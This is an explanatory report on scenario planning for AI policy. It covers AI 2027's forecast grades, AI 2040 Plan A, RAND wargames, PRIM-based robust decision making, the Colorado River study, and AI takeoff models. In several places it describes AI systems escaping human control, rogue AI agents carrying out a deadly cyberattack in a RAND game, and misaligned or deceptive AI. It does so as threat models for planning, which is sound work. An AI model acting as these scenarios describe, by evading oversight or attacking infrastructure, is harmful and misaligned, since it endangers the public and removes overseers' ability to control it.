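At 65% of the predicted pace, a year of the story takes about 18 months, and the period from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. But the 65% depends on how the team combined its results. Averaging by category gave between 58% and 66%, while the 15 individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The team averaged by category because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, and it did not want one subject to dominate. This is reasonable, but the choice of average changed the grade by up to 26 percentage points.

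In August 2026, the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the pace at 70–90%, and Kokotajlo put it at about 75%. AI progress had not necessarily sped up, because the team had also dropped some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmarks on which the story had done badly. The team thought its chapter on early 2026, "Coding Automation", had been very accurate, but considered the next one, "China Wakes Up", more of a miss because it had seen no sign that Beijing had merged its AI projects.

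The AI Futures Project had become more confident in its original date by 10 November 2026, when it published an update called "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who also expects rapid progress, disagreed. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he thought the chance of AI that could fully automate AI research in 2027 was below 50%, and worried that some people were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline.

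The team that wrote the story also assigned these grades, and its predictions for 2025 were easy because they mostly extended existing trends by a few months. The part that matters most to governments, in which AI research escapes human control, was still in the future when the team did the grading.

For an official testing a policy, the details that drive the actors' choices matter more than the average pace. The last row of the table, for instance, changes the liability example. If OpenBrain's closest rivals are American companies only weeks behind, much of the pressure to keep using Agent-4 comes from firms that Congress could slow down along with OpenBrain. A domestic law could then do more than the original story suggests, even with DeepCent still in the race.

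### AI 2040: Plan A

The AI Futures Project's second long story, *AI 2040: Plan A*, released in July 2026, describes what the group thinks should happen and considers "plausible enough to aim for". In the story, government action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

In the scenario that the Japanese technology outlet ITmedia describes, the United States and China agree in 2029 to pause the development of new models while people continue to use existing ones. By 2030, most countries have joined a consortium that manages AI development. From 2030 to 2035, the consortium allows AI to reach the level of top human experts but no higher. AI and robots do about 85% of all work by 2035, and the US government pays each citizen a dividend of around $1 million a year. Researchers spend the next four years learning to train AI that is reliably honest and to verify that it is safe, and governments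 loosen the limits only after that.

A reader of the announcement effectively applied scenario scrutiny to Plan A. He argued that the story rests on an unstated assumption that by 2028 American politicians will have accepted the AI safety community's view of a race to superintelligence with China. He also asked why the US government never takes over the AI companies in the story, since they are so unpopular and a takeover would be a simple promise for a presidential candidate to make. Both objections concern the incentives of politicians, whom the plan relies on to act first.

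Timing is a more serious problem. The 2029 agreement comes a year before superintelligence would otherwise arrive. If the intelligence explosion happens in 2027, as the group's November headline says, the agreement comes about two years too late. The group has been working on faster measures, including an 18 November proposal to slow frontier AI development by reallocating companies' computing power. But Plan A shows how much a detailed plan can depend on a date that the group keeps revising. Mowshowitz concludes that a plan should not need more time than 2027 allows, and should still work if the crucial events come later.

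### RAND's games

In a game, other people supply the reactions that a person writing a story alone has to imagine. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* reports that the institute has run hundreds of simulations of crises caused by advanced AI. Most of the published results come from its Infinite Potential series, in which 10 to 16 people spend two hours discussing a crisis that gets worse halfway through.

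*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one scenario, "Robot Insurgency". The players act as senior officials advising the US president, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, power and water systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading around the world.

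The players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to deter or pre-empt further Chinese action, for example around Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks. A government could hardly do both at once. The players found some measures that made sense whoever the attacker was, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating possibly compromised data centres. They also wanted faster ways to trace attacks and analyse AI models, and a response plan written before any crisis.

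Players in other games raised different concerns. In "Two Moonshots", players' advice depended on how much time they thought they had (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). Those who believed that the first country to build artificial general intelligence would gain a decisive advantage wanted to bypass the government's normal procedures. In "Viral Uplift", players asked for better biological surveillance and early warning (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026, *Infinite Potential*).

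The largest published groups of games are in three RAND reports. *Infinite Potential*, on economic disruption, covers 26 games played between April 2025 and May 2026. At the usual size, these would have had between 260 and 416 places for players in total. Players in nearly every game warned that AI could displace workers faster than retraining or unemployment systems could respond. They recommended that governments monitor the labour market in real time and authorise emergency spending in advance. Of the other two reports, one covers 26 games and the other covers 17 with a European focus. The periods overlap and at least one scenario appears in two of the reports, so adding the totals could count some games twice.

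The games are good for finding gaps. In all four runs of Robot Insurgency, players doubted that the US government could carry out a large-scale shutdown of compromised machines. Their doubt is reason enough for someone in government to find out whether it can, even without a comparison group.

But the games provide little evidence that the players' recommendations would work. Every group wanted to know who had carried out the attack, which was to be expected because RAND had withheld that information. RAND had written the second turn in advance, so the AI agents spread regardless of what the players had advised in the first. Of the 50 players in the four runs, 33 were analysts from RAND or other research organisations, so the results do not simply show what experienced officials would do.

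RAND could test a recommendation by giving half the groups a specialist unit that traces AI attacks and checking whether they make better decisions than the other half. It could test whether playing changes people's minds by having some officials play and others read a briefing on the same crisis. The Robot Insurgency games included neither comparison, and RAND made small changes to the scenario between runs. Smith and colleagues leave judgements about the best policies to future analysis of more runs. More runs would show which recommendations come up most often, but not whether those recommendations are good.

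### Ten likely steps

Stories and games follow one path, and a long path is unlikely even when every step seems likely. Suppose a story has ten steps, each with an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, and with 20 such steps it is about 1%.

Detail can make a story feel more likely. "The United States and China sign an AI agreement in 2029" may sound doubtful. "After rogue AI agents shut down ports in both countries, the United States and China sign an AI agreement in 2029" may sound more convincing because it includes a reason. But the second statement cannot be more likely than the first, because whenever the second is true, so is the first. The AI Futures Project admits that writing a story in great detail may lead the author to overestimate how likely it is. It cites the simulation heuristic, people's tendency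 to rate events as more likely when they can easily imagine them. It also acknowledges that a story does not show which parts its author is confident about, since readers do not want to be told that the government nationalises the AI companies "with 38% probability".

The 11% is the chance of that exact story, though, and the same danger could arise in other ways. A company could lose control of an AI system in 2027 or 2031, with a Chinese rival two months or two years behind, and the total risk includes all of these paths. So the 11% is a good reason not to plan around AI 2027's exact timetable, but it doesn't justify dismissing the loss of control that the scenario describes.

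An unlikely story can also expose a flaw in a policy. In the liability example, the policy's failure depends on perhaps three of the events in AI 2027: a company uses a dangerous system internally, it cannot tell whether the system is safe, and a rival is close enough that the company would lose its lead by stopping. If each of these has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all three is about 51%, nearly five times that of the ten-step story. These numbers are made up, but a critic can find the essential conditions in any story by removing one detail at a time and checking whether the policy still fails. Here it still fails without OpenBrain's name or the exact speed-up. Without the nearby rival, though, OpenBrain could stop and keep its lead, and the fear of a lawsuit might be enough to make it stop.

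A story in which a policy succeeds deserves more suspicion than one in which it fails. If a plan needs ten steps to go right, with no fallback, and each step has an 80% chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded, the plan has an 11% chance of working. An official can therefore learn more from a story of failure than from an equally detailed story of success.

Still, a determined critic can invent a story of failure for any policy, and officials cannot judge from a single story whether the conditions it depends on are likely enough to justify an expensive fix.

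## How a simulation produces scenarios

An analyst can use a computer simulation to test a policy in thousands of possible futures instead of a single story, including many in which the policy works, and then look for what the failures have in common. If a rule fails only when AI progress is fast and developers are slow to report it, officials know what to repair and have some reason to leave the rest of the rule alone.

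Robust decision making applies exploratory modelling to a proposed policy in a fixed order of steps.

### From one policy to a thousand futures

The analysts first list the uncertainties, the policies, the relationships in the model and the measures of success. Suppose a ministry wants to know whether it can rely on voluntary reporting, under which developers tell the government about dangerous capabilities but need no permission to release an AI model. The example uses invented numbers and makes the big assumption that the ministry has a usable model of AI progress.

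The uncertainties are things the ministry cannot control or predict, such as how fast AI improves and how long developers use a model internally before they report it. The policies are voluntary reporting and any alternatives. The relationships are the equations that turn assumptions and a policy into an outcome, for example by calculating how many dangerous models come into use before anyone outside the company has tested them. The ministry measures success with a single loss score, which adds the harm from AI to the cost of the rules. A real study might use dozens of measures.

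Next, the analysts give each uncertainty a range, such as a reporting delay of 0 to 24 months, and choose which combinations of values to run. They can't run them all, because ten uncertainties with ten values each make ten billion combinations. A common shortcut is Latin hypercube sampling. For 1,000 runs, the analysts cut every range into 1,000 equal slices, take one value from each slice, and combine the values of different uncertainties at random. The runs cover each range from end to end, although most combinations remain untried.

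The analysts run every policy in the same 1,000 futures, so three policies need 3,000 runs. If each policy had its own sample, one might look better only because its futures were easier.

The analysts then mark the runs in which the policy fails. If the ministry decides that a loss above 50 is unacceptable, voluntary reporting might fail in 200 of its 1,000 runs. That 20% is the share of runs that failed, not the probability that the policy will fail, because the analysts did not know which values were likely and spread the runs evenly across the ranges.

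Marking failures is hard because a run usually produces a series of numbers over time that analysts have to reduce to a pass or a fail. Steinmann, van der Zwet and Keijser (2024), in *Simulation-based generation and analysis of multidimensional future scenarios with time series clustering*, note that analysts often check only the last value in the series. A ministry that did this would approve a policy under which losses soared in 2029 but fell back by 2035. Steinmann et al. instead group the runs by how the numbers change over the whole period, then look for the conditions behind each group. They demonstrate this on a model of a fictional protest movement, which can grow, fade or turn violent.

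### How PRIM finds the failures

Scenario discovery means finding the conditions that the failures share. If there are only two uncertainties, an analyst could plot the runs and draw a rectangle around most of the failures by eye, but ten uncertainties require an algorithm. The usual choice is the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), which the statisticians Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher published in 1999.

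PRIM starts with a box that contains all 1,000 runs, of which 20% are failures. It compares possible cuts, each of which removes a thin slice, typically 5% of the runs, from one end of one uncertainty's range. Ten uncertainties give 20 possible slices of 50 runs each. Cutting a slice with the average 10 failures leaves 190 failures among 950 runs, which is still 20%. But if the 50 runs with the shortest reporting delays contain no failures, cutting them leaves 200 failures among 950 runs, or about 21%.

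PRIM makes whichever cut raises the share of failures most, then repeats this on the smaller box. After 27 cuts of 5%, about 250 runs remain. The method is "patient" because each cut is small, so one poor choice does little damage. After the last cut, PRIM tries adding thin slices back in case it has removed too much.

Suppose the final box contains 250 runs, and voluntary reporting fails in 150 of them. Analysts judge the box by two percentages:

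- Coverage is the share of all failures that the box contains. Here it is 150 out of 200, or 75%.
- Density is the share of runs in the box that are failures. Here it is 150 out of 250, or 60%, compared with 20% across all the runs.

The other 50 failures are scattered among the 750 runs outside the box, where voluntary reporting fails 6.7% of the time. It is therefore nine times as likely to fail inside the box as outside.

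The edges of the box can be stated as a sentence, which is the scenario. For the ministry, it might be "AI capability doubles in under seven months and developers take more than a year to report a new model". Someone can then write a narrative around it. No one has to propose this scenario in advance, but the model has to include reporting delays.

Boxes with higher density usually have lower coverage. The original box, with all 1,000 runs, has 100% coverage but 20% density. A box with 38 failures among 40 runs has 95% density but 19% coverage. PRIM records the sequence of boxes, and the analyst picks one. A ministry that wants to know about nearly every way its policy could fail should favour coverage. If it plans to do something expensive whenever the conditions in the box hold, it should care more about density, because low density means many false alarms.

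The analyst can also set aside the first box and run PRIM again on the other 750 runs. If a second box contains 60 runs, 30 of them remaining failures, the two boxes together have a coverage of 90% and a density of 58%. The second box raises coverage a lot and lowers density only slightly, but it gives officials two scenarios to remember.

PRIM can also add conditions that don't matter, because some pattern will appear by chance in almost any set of runs. *Modeling Uncertainty in IAV* (Lempert 2016) reproduces two checks on a scenario from a study of a proposed renewable-energy target in the United States. The scenario used four conditions to describe the costliest 10% of 882 runs. When the analysts repeated the search on random subsets of the runs, the weakest condition, the cost of producing biofuel, appeared 90% of the time. But it failed a significance test, with a p-value of 0.19 against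 the usual cut-off of 0.05. Because the two checks gave conflicting results, an analyst would still have to decide whether to include biofuel cost in the scenario.

### Are there better algorithms?

Each side of a PRIM box limits only one uncertainty, so boxes fit poorly when failure depends on how two uncertainties compare. Suppose a licensing rule fails whenever developers submit more models than the regulator can test, and both numbers vary evenly between 0 and 100 a year. On a chart, the failures fill the triangle on one side of a diagonal line. The largest box that contains only failures has at least 50 submissions and capacity for at most 50 tests, and it covers half of the failures. If the box instead includes cases with at least 30 submissions and capacity for at most 70 tests, coverage rises to 82%, but density falls to 84%.

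In *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery*, Ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel (2026) of Delft University of Technology tested whether other algorithms handle such cases better. They replaced the simulation with geometric shapes so that they knew in advance which region each algorithm should find. They blurred the edges of the shapes because a real model rarely has a clean line between success and failure.

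They compared PRIM with two other algorithms on 10,000 points for each shape. CART (classification and regression trees) repeatedly divides the space in two, each time along a single uncertainty. HHCART(D) does the same but can also make slanted cuts, so it should do well on tilted shapes.

| Shape | Algorithm | Coverage | Density | Regions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted rectangle | PRIM | 79% | 80% | 1 |
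| Tilted rectangle | CART | 70% | 86% | 3 |
| Tilted rectangle | HHCART(D) | 80% | 84% | 2, with slanted sides |
| Barbell | PRIM | 68% | 93% | 2 |
| Barbell | CART | 77% | 90% | 4 |
| Barbell | HHCART(D) | 88% | 79% | 1, with slanted sides |

Ter Horst and colleagues conclude that PRIM is still the algorithm of choice, although HHCART(D) was more accurate on the tilted rectangle, with higher coverage and density. PRIM's advantage is that people can understand its results. A slanted cut produces a rule such as "0.6 times GDP growth, minus 0.4 times the fuel price, plus 1.2 times investment risk, is at most 2.5", which few ministers could readily use.

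This is a reasonable argument, but the team measured how understandable the results were by the number of regions and the complexity of the rules, without asking any officials. They also chose PRIM's boxes by hand, so another analyst might have reported different percentages. The comparison used only two shapes with two uncertainties each. The team had designed a harder stage with up to 30 dimensions, most of them irrelevant, but did not run it because HHCART(D) had not done well enough to justify continuing. The results are therefore a good reason not to switch to HHCART(D), but they don't show how reliably PRIM would pick out the two factors that matter from a list of 30.

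The analyst can often avoid the problem by describing the runs with a new variable, but has to think of that variable first. In the licensing example, the analyst could give PRIM the number of submissions minus the number of tests the regulator can do. A single condition, that this number is above zero, then separates the failures from the other runs exactly.

### Revising the policy and comparing regrets

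The ministry can use the box to decide what to fix. If voluntary reporting fails when progress is fast and reports are late, the ministry could require developers to get a licence before using a powerful new model, even internally. It could introduce licensing now, or pass a law that starts licensing when a trigger is met, such as an AI system passing a set of tests in AI research.

The analysts run both alternatives through the same futures and through new ones designed to make them fail. Licensing might work well in the box where voluntary reporting failed but badly when progress stalls, because developers then pay for a system that prevents little harm. The analysts look for new failures, revise the policies and run everything again. They stop when the remaining failures would cost too much to prevent, or when they can't think of further changes to try.

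At the end, the ministry usually has several policies that are each best in some futures. One way to choose between them is by regret, which is the loss from a policy in a given future minus the loss from the best available policy in that future. The table takes three futures from the example, with the regret in brackets after each loss:

| Policy | Slow progress | Continued progress | Take-off | Largest regret |
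|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary reporting | 0 (0) | 20 (5) | 100 (60) | 60 |
| Licensing now | 30 (30) | 25 (10) | 40 (0) | 30 |
| Licensing on a trigger | 5 (5) | 15 (0) | 55 (15) | 15 |

In take-off, for example, the best policy is licensing now, with a loss of 40. Voluntary reporting loses 100, so its regret is 60. Licensing on a trigger loses 55, so its regret is 15. The triggered policy is the best choice only under continued progress, but its regret is at most 15 in any of the three futures, which is the smallest maximum regret of any policy in the table. The same losses could be used to work out break-even probabilities, but comparing regrets doesn't require anyone to say how likely take-off is.

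This result depends on the trigger working. Suppose the tests miss the dangerous capability for several months, licensing starts late, and the triggered policy's loss in take-off rises from 55 to 80. Its largest regret is then 40, and licensing now has the smallest maximum regret, at 30. The two policies tie at a take-off loss of 70, so the ministry can tolerate only a little delay. It should find out how late the trigger could plausibly fire before it passes the law.

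Adding an option that nobody wants can change which policy ranks best by regret, even if the losses of the other policies stay the same. Suppose someone adds a temporary ban on frontier AI to the original table, with losses of 90 under slow progress, 70 under continued progress and 5 in take-off. The ban ranks poorly because its largest regret is 90. But it lowers the best achievable loss in take-off from 40 to 5, which raises the largest regret of the triggered policy from 15 to 50 and that of licensing now from 30 to 35. The best choice is then licensing now. A lobbyist could exploit this by insisting that the ministry consider an extreme option.

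A policy can also have low regret and still turn out badly. Immediate licensing has zero regret in take-off because every other policy does worse, but it still loses 40. An alternative test is whether a policy's loss stays within an acceptable limit in every future. With a limit of 50, as in the ministry's test, immediate licensing passes in all three futures and the triggered policy fails in take-off, which reverses the ranking by regret. With a limit of 60, both pass. It makes sense to report both measures and explain any disagreement between them.

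With thousands of futures instead of three, a policy's largest regret may come from a single unusual run, so analysts often measure the share of futures in which its regret stays low. That share depends on how they sampled the futures, so it isn't the probability that regret will be low.

### The Colorado River

Water planners have used these methods on a much larger scale. The Colorado River supplies nearly 40 million people, and seven US states have claims on it. In 2010, those states and the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the river's largest dams, began testing whether the system could meet demand until 2060. The bureau published the results in the *Colorado River Basin Water Supply and Demand Study* (2012).

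The team used 1,959 possible sequences of river flow. Of these, 103 came from about a century of measurements, 1,244 from reconstructions going back nearly 1,250 years, 500 from a blend of the two, and 112 from climate models. The team combined each sequence with six projections of demand and two sets of rules for running the main reservoirs after 2026, which gave 1,959 × 6 × 2 = 23,508 futures. An existing model of the river then calculated monthly flows and reservoir levels for each future.

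Almost two-thirds of the flow sequences came from the long reconstructions and fewer than 6% from climate models, so a simple count of failures would have mostly reflected the distant past. To prevent this, the Bureau of Reclamation repeated randomly chosen sequences until all four groups were the same size. Weighting the groups equally is also a judgement, but the team tried other weightings and found that the conditions behind the failures changed only modestly.

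One test was whether Lake Mead, the reservoir behind Hoover Dam, would fall below 1,000 feet above sea level, the lowest level at which southern Nevada's water authority could then pump from it. Under existing management, this happened at least once before the end of 2026 in 13% of runs, and at least once between 2041 and 2060 in 40%. These failures also became more common in runs based on past flows, so climate change did not cause all of them.

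Two conditions described the futures in which Lake Mead was vulnerable. The river's flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year (about 18.5 cubic kilometres) over the whole period, and there was a drought in which the average stayed below 13 million. The first condition was to be expected, since a 1922 agreement had divided exactly 15 million acre-feet a year among the states. Planners learned from the second that they also had to worry about a long dry spell, and roughly how severe it would have to be.

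To find that condition, the team had to summarise the flow sequences, because it could not draw a simple box around the hundreds of monthly figures in each one. The Bureau of Reclamation described each sequence by its average, its trend, its variability, and its wettest and driest periods of five, eight and ten years. The driest eight-year period turned out to be one of the two main drivers of failure. In his 2016 talk, Lempert calls the other uncertainties, including demand, less important.

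That may understate the importance of demand. The bureau found that Lake Mead's vulnerability in 2041–2060 varied about as much between demand projections as between the four groups of flow sequences. Each of those groups mixes wet and dry futures, which probably makes flow look less important than it is. Still, states can influence water use but not rainfall, so demand deserves attention even if it explains fewer of the failures.

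The planners responded with four packages of measures, including water conservation, reuse of wastewater and desalination. One package contained the measures that improved reliability most, another favoured the environment, a third combined the first two, and the last contained only the measures those two shared. The team first tested introducing measures as soon as they became available. It then tested packages in which low reservoirs or several years of low flow triggered the next measure on the list.

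A follow-up by the RAND researcher Evan Bloom compared these approaches by regret, which he measured as the extra water needed to keep Lake Mead at 1,000 feet. The pattern resembled the one in the invented licensing table. Regret was high in dry futures if planners carried on as before, and in wet futures if they did everything. Strategies with triggers had more balanced results. But in the driest group of futures, which Lempert labels "Transformative", every strategy on the planners' list failed, including those with triggers.

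The states and the federal government went on to develop some of the least-regret measures, but these were not enough to secure the river. By December 2025, according to *Colorado River Insights, 2025* (2025), the reservoirs were more than two-thirds empty and cooperation between the seven states might have reached its breaking point. Low reservoirs were among the risks identified in the analysis, so they don't show that it was wrong. But in the simulation a manager introduced the next measure whenever a trigger was met, while in reality seven states had to agree on who would give up water.

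The government still uses this approach. In January 2026, it published five options for managing the river after the existing rules expire at the end of the year. Scientists do not agree on how likely different future flows are, so the Bureau of Reclamation tested the options without assigning probabilities and looked for ones that performed acceptably across a broad range of conditions. The summary in its draft environmental impact statement, *Post-2026 Colorado River Reservoir Operations DEIS* (2026), published before the government chose an option, warns that in critically dry futures even unprecedented cuts in water use may not stabilise the reservoirs.

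### Choices the computer cannot make

Planners don't have to believe a model's forecasts to use it this way. Lempert describes a public meeting where someone asked a planning director at the Metropolitan Water District of Southern California whether he trusted the climate models. The director replied that he didn't necessarily trust the models, but he did trust the agency's contingency plans. This attitude is sensible as long as the model includes the futures in which the plans would fail, which depends on choices people made before running it.

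The ranges are one such choice. Suppose a compute threshold stops working once AI training becomes more than eight times as efficient in a year. If analysts vary the annual improvement evenly from zero to ten times, the threshold fails in 20% of the runs. If they go up to 16 times, the same policy fails in half. If they stop at eight, it never fails, and PRIM has no failures to analyze. Critics of the 2026 Colorado draft raised this kind of objection. Aspen Journalism's *Colorado River experts say some management options don't go far enough* reports that some experts and water managers thought the draft's flow estimates did not allow for future scarcity caused by climate change.

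Very wide ranges are only a partial solution, because they may fill the sample with impossible futures. If analysts vary each uncertainty independently, they will combine values that contradict each other, and PRIM may draw its box around those combinations. Experts who build scenarios by hand remove such combinations, and modellers need to do something similar. In the Colorado study, for instance, the team linked water demand to the weather in the runs based on climate models.

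The definition of failure matters just as much. In the Colorado study, Lake Mead fell below 1,000 feet between 2041 and 2060 in 40% of runs, but below 1,050 feet, the level planners used for hydropower, in 70%. Raising the threshold by 50 feet (15 metres) makes the same plan look much worse. Both levels had a physical basis, but the Bureau of Reclamation found it harder to say what was unacceptable for recreation and wildlife. It therefore simulated the river with past flows and 2015 levels of demand, and counted a large enough departure from those results as a failure. That treats roughly recent conditions as acceptable, and someone who thought the river's wildlife was already in trouble would have set a stricter standard.

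An analyst can test different ranges and thresholds by running the model again. An omitted variable is more dangerous because nothing in the results shows that it is missing. For example, the Colorado team found that the river's salinity stayed within its limits, but the team's model could calculate salinity for only two of the four groups of flow sequences, and the climate-model futures were not among them. A reader who saw only the headline result would have thought salinity was not a problem in those futures, although nobody had tested it there.

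Lempert recommends that analysts ask, after each round of tests, which factors outside the model would break the proposed strategy. For the Colorado, he suggested adding economic models so planners could examine wider use of water markets. Analysts cannot answer his question with the model alone, so they have to rely on people who know the subject and can imagine how a plan might go wrong. A detailed story is useful for this even if it is unlikely. If experts describe a future in which the states refuse to share the cuts, or in which a developer hides a dangerous model from the regulator, the analysts can add it to the simulation and test how often it matters.

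## What simulations of AI progress can and cannot supply

Colorado River planners could test their policies in 23,508 futures because they already had a working model of the river. AI policymakers have no comparable model. Researchers have simulated how quickly AI might automate its own development, what automation might do to the economy, and how much damage criminals might do with AI's help. These simulations can give a government a rough idea of how much time it has, but they leave out most of what determines whether a rule works, such as how developers, regulators and rival states respond to it.

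### Davidson's takeoff model

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. He weighted tasks by their economic value in 2020.

He measured progress in "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for the quality of the algorithms. If a better algorithm gets the same result with half the computation, each unit of computation counts double. The effective compute in the largest training run is then a product of three things:

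effective compute = software quality × computation per dollar × dollars spent

Because the three factors multiply, their growth rates add up to the growth rate of effective compute. Davidson's best guess was that full automation needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20% automation. He estimated that human investment alone would increase effective compute about tenfold every two years. At that rate, the four tenfold increases needed to go from 20% to full automation would take about eight years.

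The distance is the weakest part of this calculation. Davidson thought any factor from 10 to 100 million was plausible, and called his guesses "weakly informed by evidence from ML and biology". At the same speed, a factor of 10 would take two years and a factor of 100 million would take 16.

The full simulation adds a feedback loop. As AI automates more tasks, it does more of the research into software and chips, which makes the next AI system more capable. Automation also grows the economy, which leaves more money for training. With Davidson's best-guess inputs, a more careful treatment of human investment lengthened the transition from eight years to twelve, and the feedback from automation then cut it to five.

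The research institute Epoch AI wrote the code for Davidson's model. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* lets anyone change the inputs, and summarises 10,000 runs with randomly drawn values, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. In the results Davidson reports, takeoff took a median of 2.9 years. It took less than 0.8 years in a tenth of the runs and more than 12.5 years in another tenth.

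An official can use these figures to check whether a law would take effect in time. Suppose a government starts drafting a licensing law once AI could automate a fifth of cognitive tasks, and needs three years to bring it into force. In slightly more than half of the runs, AI could do every cognitive task before the law took effect. If the government needed only 14 months, this would happen in about a fifth of the runs. These shares depend on how likely Davidson thought each input was, unlike the shares in robust decision making, where analysts usually spread the runs evenly across the possible inputs.

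In most of the model's simulated journeys of under a year, the distance was short and developers still had plenty of room to move more of the world's AI chips into the largest training run. This is the kind of condition that PRIM looks for, though PRIM wasn't needed to find it, and a government could try to monitor it.

Testing the licensing law itself is much harder. A user could imitate a cap on training by lowering developers' spending, but the simulated developers can't hide a model, move abroad or lobby for an exemption. The simulation also doesn't measure harm. It can predict when AI might add $10 trillion a year to the economy, but Davidson says it cannot predict when AI will become superhuman at deception, or whether a misaligned system will kill everyone.

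Even the economic predictions leave out important delays. Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* separates what AI can do from its effect on the world, because regulation or safety concerns might keep a capable system out of use for decades. Output also depends on physical equipment, so with equipment and technology held fixed, even unlimited cognitive labour would raise the model's economic output only about fourfold. A labour ministry should therefore not read "100% of tasks" as a forecast of unemployment.

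Davidson adjusted his Monte Carlo results by eye to allow for sudden breakthroughs and slow deployment. His median stayed at about three years, but he put a 10% chance on less than 0.3 years and 10% on more than 20. His median date for full automation was 2043, but Sarma and colleagues report that putting newer trends into models of this kind gives central estimates of around 2030.

### GATE and the economy

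Epoch AI later built a model with a much more detailed economy. *GATE* (2025) describes its three connected parts. In the first, investment in chips and research produces effective compute. In the second, developers split that compute between training AI, which determines which tasks it can do, and running it, which determines how many "digital workers" there are. In the third, people, machines and AI produce goods and services, and part of the income pays for more AI. The model's outputs include economic growth, consumption, investment and the share of tasks that AI has automated.

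One equation in *GATE* is useful for thinking about compute thresholds, even for officials who don't believe any of the dates *GATE* predicts. Developers can get better results from an AI model by letting it compute for longer on each task, so running compute can partly replace training compute. In *GATE*'s example, an AI model trained with 10³⁰ operations and given 100 times the usual running compute performs like one trained with 10³¹. A law that applied above 5 × 10³⁰ training operations would exempt the first and cover the second, although they perform alike.

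*GATE* is less useful for assessing safety rules, because it has a single imaginary planner who chooses all investment to maximise people's consumption over time. Epoch AI did this to avoid arbitrary assumptions about how AI companies compete, but it means the model leaves out races between them. In the basic version, the planner also has perfect foresight. An optional extension relaxes this assumption by making the planner uncertain about how much compute automation requires, but there is still only one decision-maker.

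Epoch AI says researchers could readily extend the model to study taxes, subsidies and labour regulation, which a finance ministry might find valuable. But the model's three parts contain no accidents, crimes or loss of control. If a rule slowed AI to prevent a disaster, the model would show mainly lost consumption and would not include the benefit of preventing the disaster.

### When slowing progress becomes acceleration

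Both models depend on what economists call the returns to research. *GATE* describes software progress with this equation:

growth rate of S = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ

S is the quality of the software and I is the amount of research. The constant θ sets the overall pace. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how strongly extra research speeds up progress, and φ (phi), when positive, measures how much harder improvements become to find as the software gets better.

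While people do the research, I grows only as fast as companies can hire and pay them. Now suppose that AI does all of it, and that software which is twice as good lets the same chips do twice as much research. Then I grows in step with S, and the equation becomes:

growth rate of S = constant × S^(λ − φ)

Everything now depends on whether λ is larger than φ. If it is smaller, each improvement makes the next one slower. If it is larger, progress keeps accelerating. The table sets φ at 1 and assumes that the first doubling of software quality takes a year:

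| λ | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for a 1,000-fold improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7% longer | 22 months | 13.9 years |
| 1.0 | The same | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.1 | 7% shorter | 6 months | 7.5 years |

The gap widens over time, so that a million-fold improvement would take 42 years with a λ of 0.9 but 11 years with a λ of 1.1. With the higher value, progress would mathematically become infinite after about 15 years. *GATE* prevents this by slowing progress as it nears physical limits.

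Researchers can't yet measure these returns precisely enough to tell which row of the table applies. If research effort has been growing steadily for a long time, the ratio of λ to φ equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. The studies that Epoch AI cites find that the computation needed for a given result halves every 9 to 16 months. If research effort had been doubling every 12 months (an invented figure), the ratio would be 1.33 at the fast end, which implies acceleration, and 0.75 at the slow end, which implies slowing.

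The form of the equation can matter even more than the values of its parameters. AI researchers also need chips for experiments, and better software doesn't create more of them. If this bottleneck means that research grows only with the square root of software quality, a 1,000-fold improvement takes 59 years instead of 7.5, with the same λ of 1.1. Running the first version 10,000 times with slightly different values of λ would never produce this result.

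### The AI Futures Project's models

The forecasts behind AI 2027 used a different measure of progress, the length of the tasks that AI can complete. The evaluation group METR defines a task's length as the time it takes a skilled person, and finds the length at which AI succeeds half the time. Sarma and colleagues report that this "time horizon" doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, with signs of faster growth toward the end of that period.

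The original timelines model extended this trend until AI could do the work of the best human programmers. In one version the doubling time stayed constant, and in another each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. In the second version, if the first doubling takes five months, all the later ones fit into the next 45 months, however many there are.

The starting point therefore has little effect on the result. If AI can do one-hour tasks today and each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, it will reach 20,000-hour tasks, roughly ten years of work, in 39 months. If it could do only one-second tasks today, it would take 47 months, so starting 3,600 times lower adds only eight months. With a constant doubling time, it would add almost five years.

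The blogger titotal made this objection in a June 2025 critique, and also argued that past data gave little support for the accelerating curve. The model's creators accepted some of the corrections but defended acceleration. They reasoned that an AI able to do any task a person can, however long, would have an infinite time horizon, which a curve with a constant doubling time never reaches. This is a fair argument that progress on this measure must accelerate at some point if such an AI is coming, but it doesn't show that the acceleration has already started or that 10% is the right figure.

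In December 2025, the group released a new model that simulates AI taking over coding and then the choice of which experiments to run. It has the same kind of feedback loop as Davidson's model, and it outputs the date of automated coding and the speed of progress after that. Users can change inputs such as the growth of computing power, but the model doesn't include a regulator.

Sarma and colleagues report that in late 2025 Kokotajlo moved his own date from about 2027 to about 2030. They consider this difference "of limited operational consequence", because informed estimates have shifted so far from the middle of the century. That is true for deciding whether to prepare at all, but a law that takes three years to pass and enforce would be in time for 2030 and too late for 2027.

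### Models of misuse

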